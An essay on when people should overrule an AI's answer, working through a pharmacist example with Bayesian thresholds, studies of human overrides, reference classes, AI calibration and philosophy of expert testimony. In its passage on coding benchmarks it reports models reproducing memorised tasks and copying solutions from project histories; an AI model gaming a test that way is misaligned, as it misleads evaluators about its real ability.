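Suppose the formula gives a 90% probability, or odds of 9 to 1, that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and you know he has just broken his leg. If people who stay at home on a given evening are a thousand times as likely to have just broken a leg as people who go to the cinema, the odds fall to 9 to 1,000, a probability of under 1%. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data behind it. You can overrule it without being a better judge of cinema-goers in general, as long as you are sure about the broken leg and know how it affects a person's plans.

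Meehl accepted overrides like this one but thought people claimed them far too often. Little of what a clinician notices about a patient is as certain or as decisive as a fracture. An evasive manner, for instance, could mean several things or nothing, yet the clinician may feel as sure of his conclusion as he would after seeing a plaster cast.

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula do so too often, and that more of their changes are wrong than right. In one study they reviewed, clinicians diagnosed brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A decision rule classified 83% of new cases correctly, while inexperienced clinicians managed 63% and experienced ones 58%. After seeing the rule's results, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%, but both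 groups would have done better by copying the rule. They were working from the same test results as the rule, so they had no extra information to justify overriding it.

Later comparisons mostly came out the same way. In a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a review of 136 studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinicians. These results are decades old and concern formulas far simpler than today's AI. They also mostly compare a person's judgement with a formula's. The pharmacist already knows that the AI has the better record, and wants to know whether she can improve on its answer by adding a fact.

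### How strong the fact has to be

When her answer is "dangerous" and the AI's is "safe", their two records favour "safe" by about 3.35 to 1. A further fact that points to danger divides these odds by *L*, its likelihood ratio in favour of danger:

odds of "safe" = 3.35 / *L*

"Dangerous" becomes the more probable answer only if *L* is greater than 3.35, meaning she is more than 3.35 times as likely to come across this fact when the combination is dangerous as when it is safe.

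A fact that favours danger by 2 to 1 leaves her credence in "safe" at about 0.63, so she should still think the AI is probably right. One that favours danger by 10 to 1 lowers it to 0.25. The note from the patient's previous hospital, which she rated at 4 to 1, barely passes the threshold and leaves her at 0.46. She should be wary of overriding the AI on so small a margin, because if she should have rated the note at only 3 to 1, the AI's answer is still more likely to be right. Two independent facts of 2 to 1 each would have the same effect as the note, but the patient's remark about a remedy and his wife's remark about the same remedy are not independent.

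The threshold depends on both records. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the pharmacist with probability *h*, and their errors are independent, it is

*a*(1 − *h*) / ((1 − *a*)*h*)

For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is only about 1.6. For one that is right 99% of the time, it is about 17.5, and the hospital note would fall far short. So as AI systems improve, their users need stronger private evidence to justify an override. A broken leg would still be enough, but many facts that could have justified overriding an older system would not.

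She can also count the remedy separately only if she learned of it after answering "dangerous", or if it adds something she hadn't used in that answer. The 3.35 already takes her answer into account, and she built her 85% record by answering in her usual way, which includes talking to patients and reading old notes. If she heard about the remedy before she answered, it has already influenced that answer, and multiplying it in again would count it twice.

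*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the AI's advice. In its model, part of the effect of AI assistance comes from the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, and people may combine that information with their own imperfectly.

If the pharmacist already knew the fact when she answered, she can check her log of past disagreements. Suppose she lost 1,425 of them and won 425, and that she held a specific fact missing from the AI's input in 57 of the losses and 85 of the wins. That is 4% of the losses and 20% of the wins, and the ratio of 5 is above the threshold. She was right in 85 of these 142 disagreements, or 60%. These figures reflect her verdict and the fact together, so she doesn't risk counting the fact twice.

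### How overrides have fared

People who overrule an algorithm often have information that it lacks. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test graded each applicant green, yellow or red, and the firms encouraged managers to consider the grade but let them hire whomever they preferred. Managers also had interviews and résumés. If they overrode the grade only when they had learned something useful from these, the managers who overrode it more often should have hired better workers.

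Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. Across 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with job tenures 6% to 7% shorter, in jobs where the median worker left after 99 days. The data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues therefore also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellows, though the estimate for yellows is noisy. Where the firms recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. Interviews may be more informative for skilled jobs, or when managers go on to supervise the people they hire, which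 these managers generally didn't.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. A judge might override the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people, which wouldn't make her a bad predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

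Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Because the court assigned judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whose judges released nearly everyone. On this estimate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better choosing their overrides by flipping a coin.

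The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so how often someone overrides an algorithm is a poor guide to whether she should. The better judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, although that case had almost no bearing on the next person's risk.

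The findings about the better judges are less secure than the average result. Ten per cent of 62 is about six people, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the evidence about how these judges used extra information as suggestive. The estimates are also too imprecise to identify the better judges, so a judge who read the study couldn't tell from it whether to trust her own overrides.

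The hiring test and the bail score were simple scoring tools, but doctors who overrule newer image-recognition systems have often done no better. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 ear images, first alone and then, three months later, with the answers of an AI that was right on 95 of them. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments. On the second reading, they accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 31.7% of those final diagnoses were correct.

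That is poor, but better than chance. The study's accuracy figures imply that the clinicians' first answers were right in at most 48 of the 499 disagreements, or about 10%, so they had some ability to tell when to keep their own answer. They would still have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. It was wrong on only five images, and the figures imply that it was right in at least 55 of the 104 cases where they rejected it. The clinicians saw the same still images as the AI and had no patient histories or chance to examine the patients, so the result is a fair measure of how well overrides work without private information.

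*Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners reached a wrong diagnosis by disregarding a correct AI suggestion in 16% of cases, and a correct diagnosis by disregarding an incorrect suggestion in about 5%. Roughly one override in four was therefore right, close to the pharmacist's 23%.

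Overriding an AI can also be the right choice. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones break easily. Most of the radiologists contradicted the tool in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them (88%), usually because the tool had missed a fracture. Each majority included at least five radiologists, so the 88% doesn't apply to one who disagrees alone.

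A policy of never overriding the AI can also lead you to accept mistakes you might have caught, as doctors sometimes do. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 (57%). Some of those physicians would presumably have made the same mistake anyway. Among physicians who couldn't see the AI's suggestions, 40% of first diagnoses matched the wrong suggestions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

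### Facts and feelings

Private information can still be useful. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists performed better on average when given contextual information that the AI didn't have, but not when given the AI's predictions. It is hard, though, to recognise which overrides rest on this kind of information.

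*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, defines an adviser's action as showing expertise if it benefits the student, if she chose it because of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and if it worked because she had matched it to that student. Recommending the same course to everyone would not qualify, even if everyone did well in it. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), the study estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly targeted in this way. A pharmacist who rejects every "safe" rating from an AI for patients over 80 would not meet this definition, because she is applying one rule to all of them and the AI probably had their ages.

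In the trial reported in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, an AI predicted which patients would soon change treatment. Oncologists disagreed in 44 of 254 survey responses, and reviewers then checked the records to find out why. In three cases the patient was too ill to start a new treatment, which is the kind of decisive fact an AI can miss. In 27, the scans showed a mixed response or slow or doubtful progression, so the oncologist may just have read the same evidence differently. In five, the reviewers found no obvious explanation. The counts don't establish who was right, but only a minority of the disagreements seem to have rested on a plain fact that the AI didn't have.

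*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a systematic review, reports other legitimate grounds for overruling an AI. Panels of cancer specialists sometimes did so because of a patient's other illnesses, bad reactions to earlier drugs or personal wishes, none of which were in the AI's input. Unlike the other two, a patient's wishes bear on which treatment to choose and not on whether the AI's prediction is true. If the pharmacist's patient says he would rather put up with pain than risk a bleed, that is a good reason not to dispense but not evidence that the combination is dangerous.

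A general feeling that something is wrong is harder to assess. The pharmacist shouldn't ignore it, because it may come from a real cue she can't name, but it has to meet the same threshold as any other evidence. Suppose she logged a strong feeling in 60% of the disagreements she won (255 cases) and 40% of those she lost (570 cases). The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. She would be right in 31% of the disagreements where she felt strongly, compared with 23% overall, which is still far too low to justify overruling the AI. The feeling might seem more reliable to her than it is, because she had it in most of the cases where she was right.

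People seem to make two mistakes here. One is to overestimate the accuracy of their own information. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that this was the main reason people underused AI predictions in fact-checking, and that distrust of the AI mattered less. The other is to give their own prediction the same weight in every case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to average their prediction with the algorithm's in this way, whether or not they have information it lacks. As a result, they give their own view too much weight in most cases and too little when they have important information that the algorithm doesn't.

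### Giving the AI the fact

Meehl could be sure that his formula did not account for the broken leg because a formula has a fixed list of inputs. A language model accepts almost any text, so the pharmacist may not know whether the AI considered something in the record, but she can usually add what was missing and ask again.

She should add only the fact, such as "The patient also takes St John's wort", and leave out her conclusion, so that the AI doesn't change its answer just to agree with her. Starting a new conversation helps for the same reason, since the old one may already contain her objections.

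A single changed answer isn't enough, because some systems give different answers to the same question, as the one Normand and colleagues tested often did. She could run the original and expanded questions ten times each. If "safe" comes back nine times without the remedy and once with it, the remedy almost certainly made the difference. A drop from nine to only seven could easily be chance. She could also replace St John's wort with a remedy she knows is harmless with these drugs. If the AI returns "dangerous" for that one too, it is reacting to the mention of any remedy, and its first changed answer is poor evidence that it used the fact properly.

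If the AI changes its answer for the right reason, it and the pharmacist no longer disagree, and she has learned that the original "safe" came from incomplete information. If the answer stays the same, she has to find out why. The AI might give a reason she can check in a reference work, such as that the remedy speeds up the breakdown of a drug the patient stopped taking last month. Her fact is then much weaker evidence of danger, and the odds are again at least 3.35 to 1 against her. But if the reference work lists a serious interaction that applies to this patient and the AI's answer doesn't account for it, she can give the fact its full weight as evidence. If the interaction favoured danger by 20 to 1, her credence in "safe" would fall to about 0.14.

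Some of what she knows will be hard to describe to the AI. If the patient just looks unwell to her, she can try to say what she sees, for example that he is pale, sweating and slow to answer. That may give the AI, or another pharmacist, facts to assess rather than a feeling. If she can't find the words, she might still take his blood pressure or call the prescriber.

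## How reliable the AI is on this particular question

Even when the pharmacist knows nothing that the AI doesn't, she can doubt that its 95% record applies to this prescription. The AI's 77% chance of being right in a disagreement depends on that record, which comes from a particular set of past questions. The set you use to estimate the reliability of a new answer is called its reference class. Her prescription belongs to many possible sets, including questions about two drugs, questions about rare drugs, questions about patients over 80 and questions asked on a Tuesday. The AI could have a different success rate in each.

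### One question, many classes

John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures are correct, but they support opposite predictions for an English person with tuberculosis.

In *The Theory of Probability*, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which you have reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain fewer cases. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) imagine an insurer who wants to know whether a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If he counts only people identical to her in every way, he has no data. He has to include people who differ from her, and the death rate he gets may depend on which differences he allows.

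Reichenbach's advice also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. In an example that Roth and Tolbert take from Bolinger, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 pay. Ten of the 1,000 are former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on everyone who attended, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. The counts in this example happen to settle whether Alfred paid, though a pharmacist's records will rarely settle a question this way. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both.

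Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem arises for other interpretations of probability as well as the frequency interpretation. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) also argues that switching to credences doesn't help, because we still have to work out which objective considerations should constrain them. If the pharmacist wants the AI's past answers to support her credence, she still has to decide which of those answers count.

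Her decision can reverse the result. Suppose the AI is right on only 60% of questions about rare drugs, while she stays at 85%. The probability that the AI is right when they disagree about a rare drug is

(0.60 × 0.15) / (0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.85) = 0.09 / 0.43 ≈ 0.21

The chance that the AI is right, given that they disagree, is now 21% instead of 77%, so she should favour her own answer. If their errors are independent, the break-even point for the AI's accuracy is again her own accuracy, 85%.

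She also needs to know her own accuracy on questions about rare drugs. If it also drops, to 70%, the AI's chance of being right rises to 39%, and if it drops to 60%, that chance rises to 50%.

### Estimating from a handful of cases

She will seldom have a figure as clear as 60%. Suppose her log contains only five checked questions about rare drugs, and the AI got three right. That is 60%, but five questions are too few to justify ignoring everything she already knew about the AI.

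One standard method treats her earlier knowledge as if it were a number of extra questions. If she gives the 95% record the weight of 20 questions, she starts with 19 right answers and 1 wrong one, and then adds the new cases:

(19 + 3) / (20 + 5) = 22 / 25 = 0.88

She therefore estimates the AI's accuracy on rare drugs at 88%, and its chance of being right when it disagrees with her about one is 56%.

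The weight of 20 is a judgement about how much the AI's accuracy varies from one class to another. In the usual statistical model (a beta distribution), it amounts to expecting the accuracy in a class to differ from 95% by about 5 percentage points, as a standard deviation. Other weights lead to quite different conclusions from the same five questions:

| Weight of the 95% record | Expected variation between classes | Estimated accuracy on rare drugs | AI's chance in a disagreement |
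|---|---|---|---|
| 5 questions | 9 points | 78% | 38% |
| 20 questions | 5 points | 88% | 56% |
| 100 questions | 2 points | 93% | 71% |

She can choose a weight less arbitrarily by looking at classes for which she has plenty of data. If the AI scores between 93% and 97% in nearly all of them, a heavy weight is reasonable. The choice also matters less as she gets more cases. If the AI had got 60 of 100 questions about rare drugs right, the weight of 20 would give an estimate of 66%, and its chance of being right in a disagreement would be 25%.

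Searching through many small classes can also mislead her. If she sorted her log into 50 classes of five questions each, she should expect an AI that is right 95% of the time to get three or fewer right in about one class by luck. Her result looks significant because the chance of a score that low in any single class is only about 2%.

### What the AI's confidence adds

You can also narrow the class by how confident the AI was. Suppose it states high confidence in 80% of its answers and is right on 98% of those, and states lower confidence in the rest and is right on 83%. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. If the pharmacist is right 85% of the time in both groups, the AI's chance of being right in a disagreement is 90% when it was confident and 46% when it wasn't.

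For this purpose, she needs the AI to state lower confidence more often when it is wrong than when it is right, but the percentages it states don't have to be accurate. An AI that attached "99%" to the first group and "95%" to the second would be badly calibrated, but she could still use the two labels if she had a record of how often the answers with each were right.

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models vary. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of percentages, and its stated confidence clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly always stated a confidence close to 25% or above 80%.

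The same test suggests that how often an AI is right when it states 90% confidence also depends on the kind of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having visited the place, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, using a measure that combined several answers to each question. The gap was 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced the gaps to 9.7 and 18.2, so the improved model was about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as the original had been on familiar ones. This is discouraging for the pharmacist,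 because she most needs a warning on unfamiliar questions.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states from the probabilities it assigns to successive pieces of text as it writes, and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. Users mostly rely on what the model states and how it behaves, but a model can have well-calibrated text probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Researchers disagree about whether text probabilities or statements are the better guide, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers are the same.

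Some evidence suggests that a model's internal state contains better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. The internal state is a long list of numbers, and *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in that space that gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer was right. The direction that governed stated confidence was almost unrelated to it, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Altering the internal state so that stated confidence matched the estimate reduced the calibration error. A developer could build this correction into a product, but a pharmacist who uses a commercial system usually can't see its internal state.

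She should put less trust in an AI's general account of its own abilities. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own skill at a described task were a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance. Their probabilities for individual cases were usually badly calibrated too, but in many tasks the models were more accurate when those probabilities were close to 0 or 1. So she would learn more from comparing the AI's confidence across two prescriptions than from asking whether it is good at pharmacology.

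### Predicting success from the question

If an AI can't reliably tell where it will fail, the difficulty of the question may be a partial guide. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Lexin Zhou and others tested several families of language models. The models failed more often on questions that people find harder, but the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for people to rely on the models completely. Larger and more heavily trained models also tended to give wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided answering. The models tested are now several generations old.

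Later work gives further reason not to judge how hard a question is for an AI by how hard it is for people. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short written answers, found no reliable association between how closely human graders agreed on a question and how well the AI graded it. This is limited evidence, because graders may disagree over a vague marking scheme even when the question is easy.

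*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used models' internal states just before they began to answer to predict how hard people found a question. TheVErank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Predictions of the model's own success rate were less accurate, at 0.40 to 0.64. Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model also matched less closely when the model reasoned for longer before answering. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found a similar gap, with 0.88 for human difficulty and 0.58 for model difficulty, but it used a different set of problems for each figure, which may explain part of the gap.

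A model's opinion about difficulty doesn't help much either. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models sorted questions from a large reading and writing test by how hard they were for people. GPT-4.1 did best, with an agreement score of 0.578, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newer GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. So when an AI's answer tells a pharmacist "this is a straightforward case", the case may still be a hard one.

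Questions that look equally hard to a person can also differ in difficulty for an AI. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared models' ordinary accuracy with how often they passed all ten slightly different versions of the same task. On one type of instruction, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0%, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, from 83.1% to 40.0%. If GPT-5's failures had been random, it would have passed all ten versions only about 66% of the time. The much higher 88.0% suggests that its failures cluster on particular tasks, in which case there is something to discover about what makes those tasks hard for it.

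The most ambitious attempt to discover it is a method called ADeLe. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, begin with the observation that the model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on a mathematics competition, and that this average says almost nothing about its chance on one very easy or very hard problem from that competition. Their method has three steps:

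1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more, according to how much it demands of abilities such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field.
2. The researchers run an AI on questions with known ratings, and record how its success falls as each demand rises. This gives the AI a level on every scale.
3. A statistical model predicts from the ratings of a new question whether that AI will answer it correctly.

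A 2026 paper in *Nature* describes a method for predicting whether an AI will answer a question correctly by comparing the AI's abilities with the question's demands. In the paper's simplest example, an AI has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method would predict failure because the AI falls short on the second ability. In a test on 15 language models with 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, the method predicted success on individual questions better than two alternatives that worked directly from the text of the questions. Its advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks.

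Two of the scales are particularly relevant to a pharmacist. One is atypicality, or how unusual a question is, which matters because an AI may answer a common question correctly only because its training data included something similar. The other is volume, because a longer task has more chances for error even when each step is easy. An AI that is right on 95% of single checks, with independent errors, would get ten checks all right only about 60% of the time. A patient with a long list of medicines may therefore belong in a different class from a patient with two, even if each check is routine.

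ADeLe also helps with the shortage of cases, because it can draw on questions about other subjects that make similar demands. But it doesn't remove the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert point out that training a statistical model amounts to finding groups of similar cases automatically. A prediction from 18 ratings is still a success rate for questions with those ratings, and the ratings may leave out what matters, such as a badly scanned prescription.

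### Why benchmark scores transfer imperfectly

Many people first estimate an AI's reliability from a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. A benchmark is one more reference class, and an AI's score can differ from one set of questions to another. In the pharmacy study by Yang and colleagues, for example, Grok 4 scored about eight percentage points lower on a larger set of questions of the same type.

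A score can also misrepresent how well a model did on the benchmark's own questions, as OpenAI found when it audited two popular coding tests. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. In each, a model receives a description of a real software problem and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model can't see. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests, for example, required a function to have a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

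That comes to 82 flawed tasks, and a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which means the models had been trained on them. Because the flaws lower scores while memorised solutions raise them, nobody can work out from the 80.9% alone how often a model would fix a problem that wasn't in its training data.

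OpenAI recommended a newer coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The company estimated the share at about 30%. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. If 30% is right, a model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Models may also have copied answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after some models took solutions from the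 projects' histories.

These audits don't establish that pharmacy tests are equally flawed, but they give the pharmacist reason to ask who checked the answer key behind any score and whether the AI could have seen the questions in training. Earlier exposure is a real concern for cases from published textbooks, like those in the study by Yang and colleagues.

Even a sound test in the right subject may not be close enough to her question. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that a model's performance varied widely between tasks that researchers built from the same dataset, and that expertise in a subject didn't explain the variation. By the same reasoning, a high score on drug interactions is weak evidence about dose adjustments for kidney failure. The AI's results on a hundred checked questions from her own pharmacy may be more useful to her than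 its results on a thousand exam questions.

### Choosing between defensible classes

Every question belongs to many classes, so a pharmacist who wants to keep her own answer can nearly always find a class in which the AI has done badly. The best way to prevent this is to decide which classes to track before any disagreement, or at least to choose them without considering which answer they favour. She should also prefer classes based on features that could plausibly affect the AI's accuracy. For example, it makes more sense to group questions by how rare the drug is than by the day of the week, because the AI has probably seen less about rare drugs in training.

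Often she won't have to choose between two estimates of the AI's accuracy. Suppose the patient is over 80 and one of the drugs is rare. She estimates that the AI is 96% accurate for patients over 80 and, from her five cases, 88% accurate for rare drugs. The AI's chance of being right in this disagreement is 81% if she uses the first estimate and 56% if she uses the second. Both are above half, so "safe" is the more probable answer either way, though how confident she can be depends on which estimate she uses.

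The choice between estimates matters if they fall on opposite sides of her own 85%. The estimate for rare drugs, based on 100 cases, was 66%, which gives the AI only a 25% chance of being right in this disagreement. She then needs to know how the AI does on rare drugs in patients over 80, and the obvious step is to look for checked cases of that kind.

Roth and Tolbert develop this idea into a procedure for anyone who makes many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two sets of estimates of the AI's reliability, one based on the rarity of the drug and the other on the patient's age. It collects the questions on which the two sets differ a lot and counts how often the AI was right. If one set puts the AI's accuracy on this group at 66% and the other at 96%, at least one of them is wrong by 15 points or more, whatever the true rate is. If the AI was right 90% of the time, the hospital can correct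 the estimates for that group and then look for the next group on which they differ. Roth and Tolbert prove that each correction makes the estimates more accurate, and that the two sets soon agree closely on nearly every question.

In their illustration, it takes roughly 34,000 cases to bring two fairly good models within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. A hospital network or an AI developer could collect that many, but a single pharmacist couldn't. They also accept that the procedure doesn't solve the problem for an individual case. If the pharmacist has no checked cases of rare drugs in patients over 80, her records leave her with a range from about 25% to 81%, and the true figure could lie outside it if the two features together are harder for the AI than either alone.

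## When the AI's answer looks obviously wrong

Sometimes the pharmacist has no useful record for a question but feels certain that the AI's answer is wrong. Suppose a prescription is for daily methotrexate to treat arthritis, and the AI returns "safe". Patients take this drug for arthritis once a week, and daily doses can kill them, so the answer looks absurd to her. Should she trust that impression over the AI's record?

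Philosophers have discussed more extreme examples. Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. In Christensen's extreme restaurant case, a friend says one person's share is more than the whole bill. In Grundmann's version, five friends have a bill of €242, and one of them says that each owes €450. Grundmann also imagines a calculator that displays "2+2=5", and Elga imagines a weather forecaster who is confident that it will rain eggplants tomorrow.

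Grundmann calls a judgement outrageous for a person who has a strong impression that it is false. Someone can have this impression without believing it. In his example, an argument looks clearly invalid to a logic student, but his instructor tells him it is valid and has no time to explain. The student should accept her verdict, although the argument may still look invalid to him. These impressions also vary between people and over time, and a claim that sounds absurd to a beginner may sound obvious to the same person ten years later.

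### Lackey's objection to preemption

Lackey objects that preemption leaves you no grounds for rejecting an absurd verdict. She imagines that her pastor, whom she regards as an authority on morals, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has a great deal of evidence against this, but on the preemption view his word has replaced all of it.

Zagzebski answers that an outrageous verdict can defeat your belief that the physician is an authority, because you trust your belief that you shouldn't take so many pills more than you trust your judgement that he is a good guide to your health. Lackey replies that this helps only people who stop trusting the authority. Anyone who goes on trusting him must still accept what he tells them. Many groups have leaders who teach that one sex or race is inferior, and their members often see nothing wrong with such claims because they learned what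 counts as reasonable from the group.

She also asks how a verdict could strike you as crazy if the evidence that makes it look crazy no longer counts. Grundmann has a good answer. You are no longer entitled to use the replaced reasons, but they still affect how things seem to you, just as an optical illusion persists after you learn that it is one.

But he agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski can't use the replaced reasons to withdraw the physician's authority. If the physician's verdict has undercut your beliefs about safe doses, they have no weight and can't defeat anything. Using them anyway would treat them as merely outweighed.

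Grundmann also denies that the absurdity of an expert's verdict can be taken as a sign that the expert misspoke, joked or took a bribe. Experts do sometimes do these things. The colleague who told Fred about the red light could have been joking, but Fred can't take the vividness of the red as a sign that he was.

### Grounds from outside the domain

Grundmann's own solution is to limit preemption to domain-specific reasons, so you can still reject a verdict on other grounds. He describes three main sources of such grounds: the views of other experts, logic and the meanings of words, and other disciplines.

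Your physician seems to hold a minority view, since you would probably have heard if doctors ever prescribed 4,000 pills an hour. The calculator's answer contradicts every mathematics textbook, and the calculator may not be more reliable than you on such an easy sum anyway. Paul's answer conflicts with the principle that a part can't be larger than the whole, which he presumably accepts himself. You don't need meteorology to doubt a forecaster who predicts a rain of potatoes, because a storm is very unlikely to pick up potatoes, which grow underground, and nothing else.

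Preemption also doesn't apply to two other kinds of verdict. A physician who tells you that you aren't in pain is using a worse method than yours, because you can feel the pain. And if an expert tells you that there are no experts, you can't believe her on her authority, since believing her would remove your reason to trust her.

Grundmann considers eight outrageous verdicts and concludes that you can reject six of them on such grounds. The exceptions are the physician's verdict about the pills and the pastor's verdict, if the listener lives in an isolated community and can't find out what other experts think. He accepts that it could then be rational to believe the physician or the pastor, because rational beliefs are sometimes false. He allows that you might need more opinions before acting on advice that could kill you, but he thinks the same applies to medical advice that sounds normal.

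The pills are a poor example for him, because even an isolated patient with no medical knowledge can do the arithmetic and see that something has gone wrong. At 4,000 an hour, the patient would have to swallow more than one pill a second, day and night. But the problem returns if a physician prescribes 200 tablets once a day, and arithmetic doesn't help in the pastor case. In these cases Grundmann's view still requires people to accept verdicts that most of us think they should reject.

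The pharmacist has plenty of outside grounds for doubting the AI about methotrexate. Reference works and her colleagues all give the arthritis dose as weekly, so even a strict preemptionist could let her reject the AI's answer of "safe". A patient alone with a chatbot may have fewer grounds, though the medicine's leaflet is one.

### What you know about your own state

Conciliatory views face a similar difficulty. Under the independence principle, you can't dismiss Paul's answer just because your own calculation shows it is wrong. In *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, Lackey (2008) argues that the force of a disagreement depends on how much justified confidence you had in your belief and on what you know about your own situation, which she calls "personal information".

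Christensen uses this idea in a variant of the restaurant case. You work out your share on paper, check it, confirm it several times on a reliable calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful, but she announces $45. An ordinary slip is very unlikely when two people have checked so thoroughly, so something odd must have happened. One of you might be joking, drunk, or checking without paying attention. You know you aren't joking and were paying attention, but you can't be nearly as sure of either about her.

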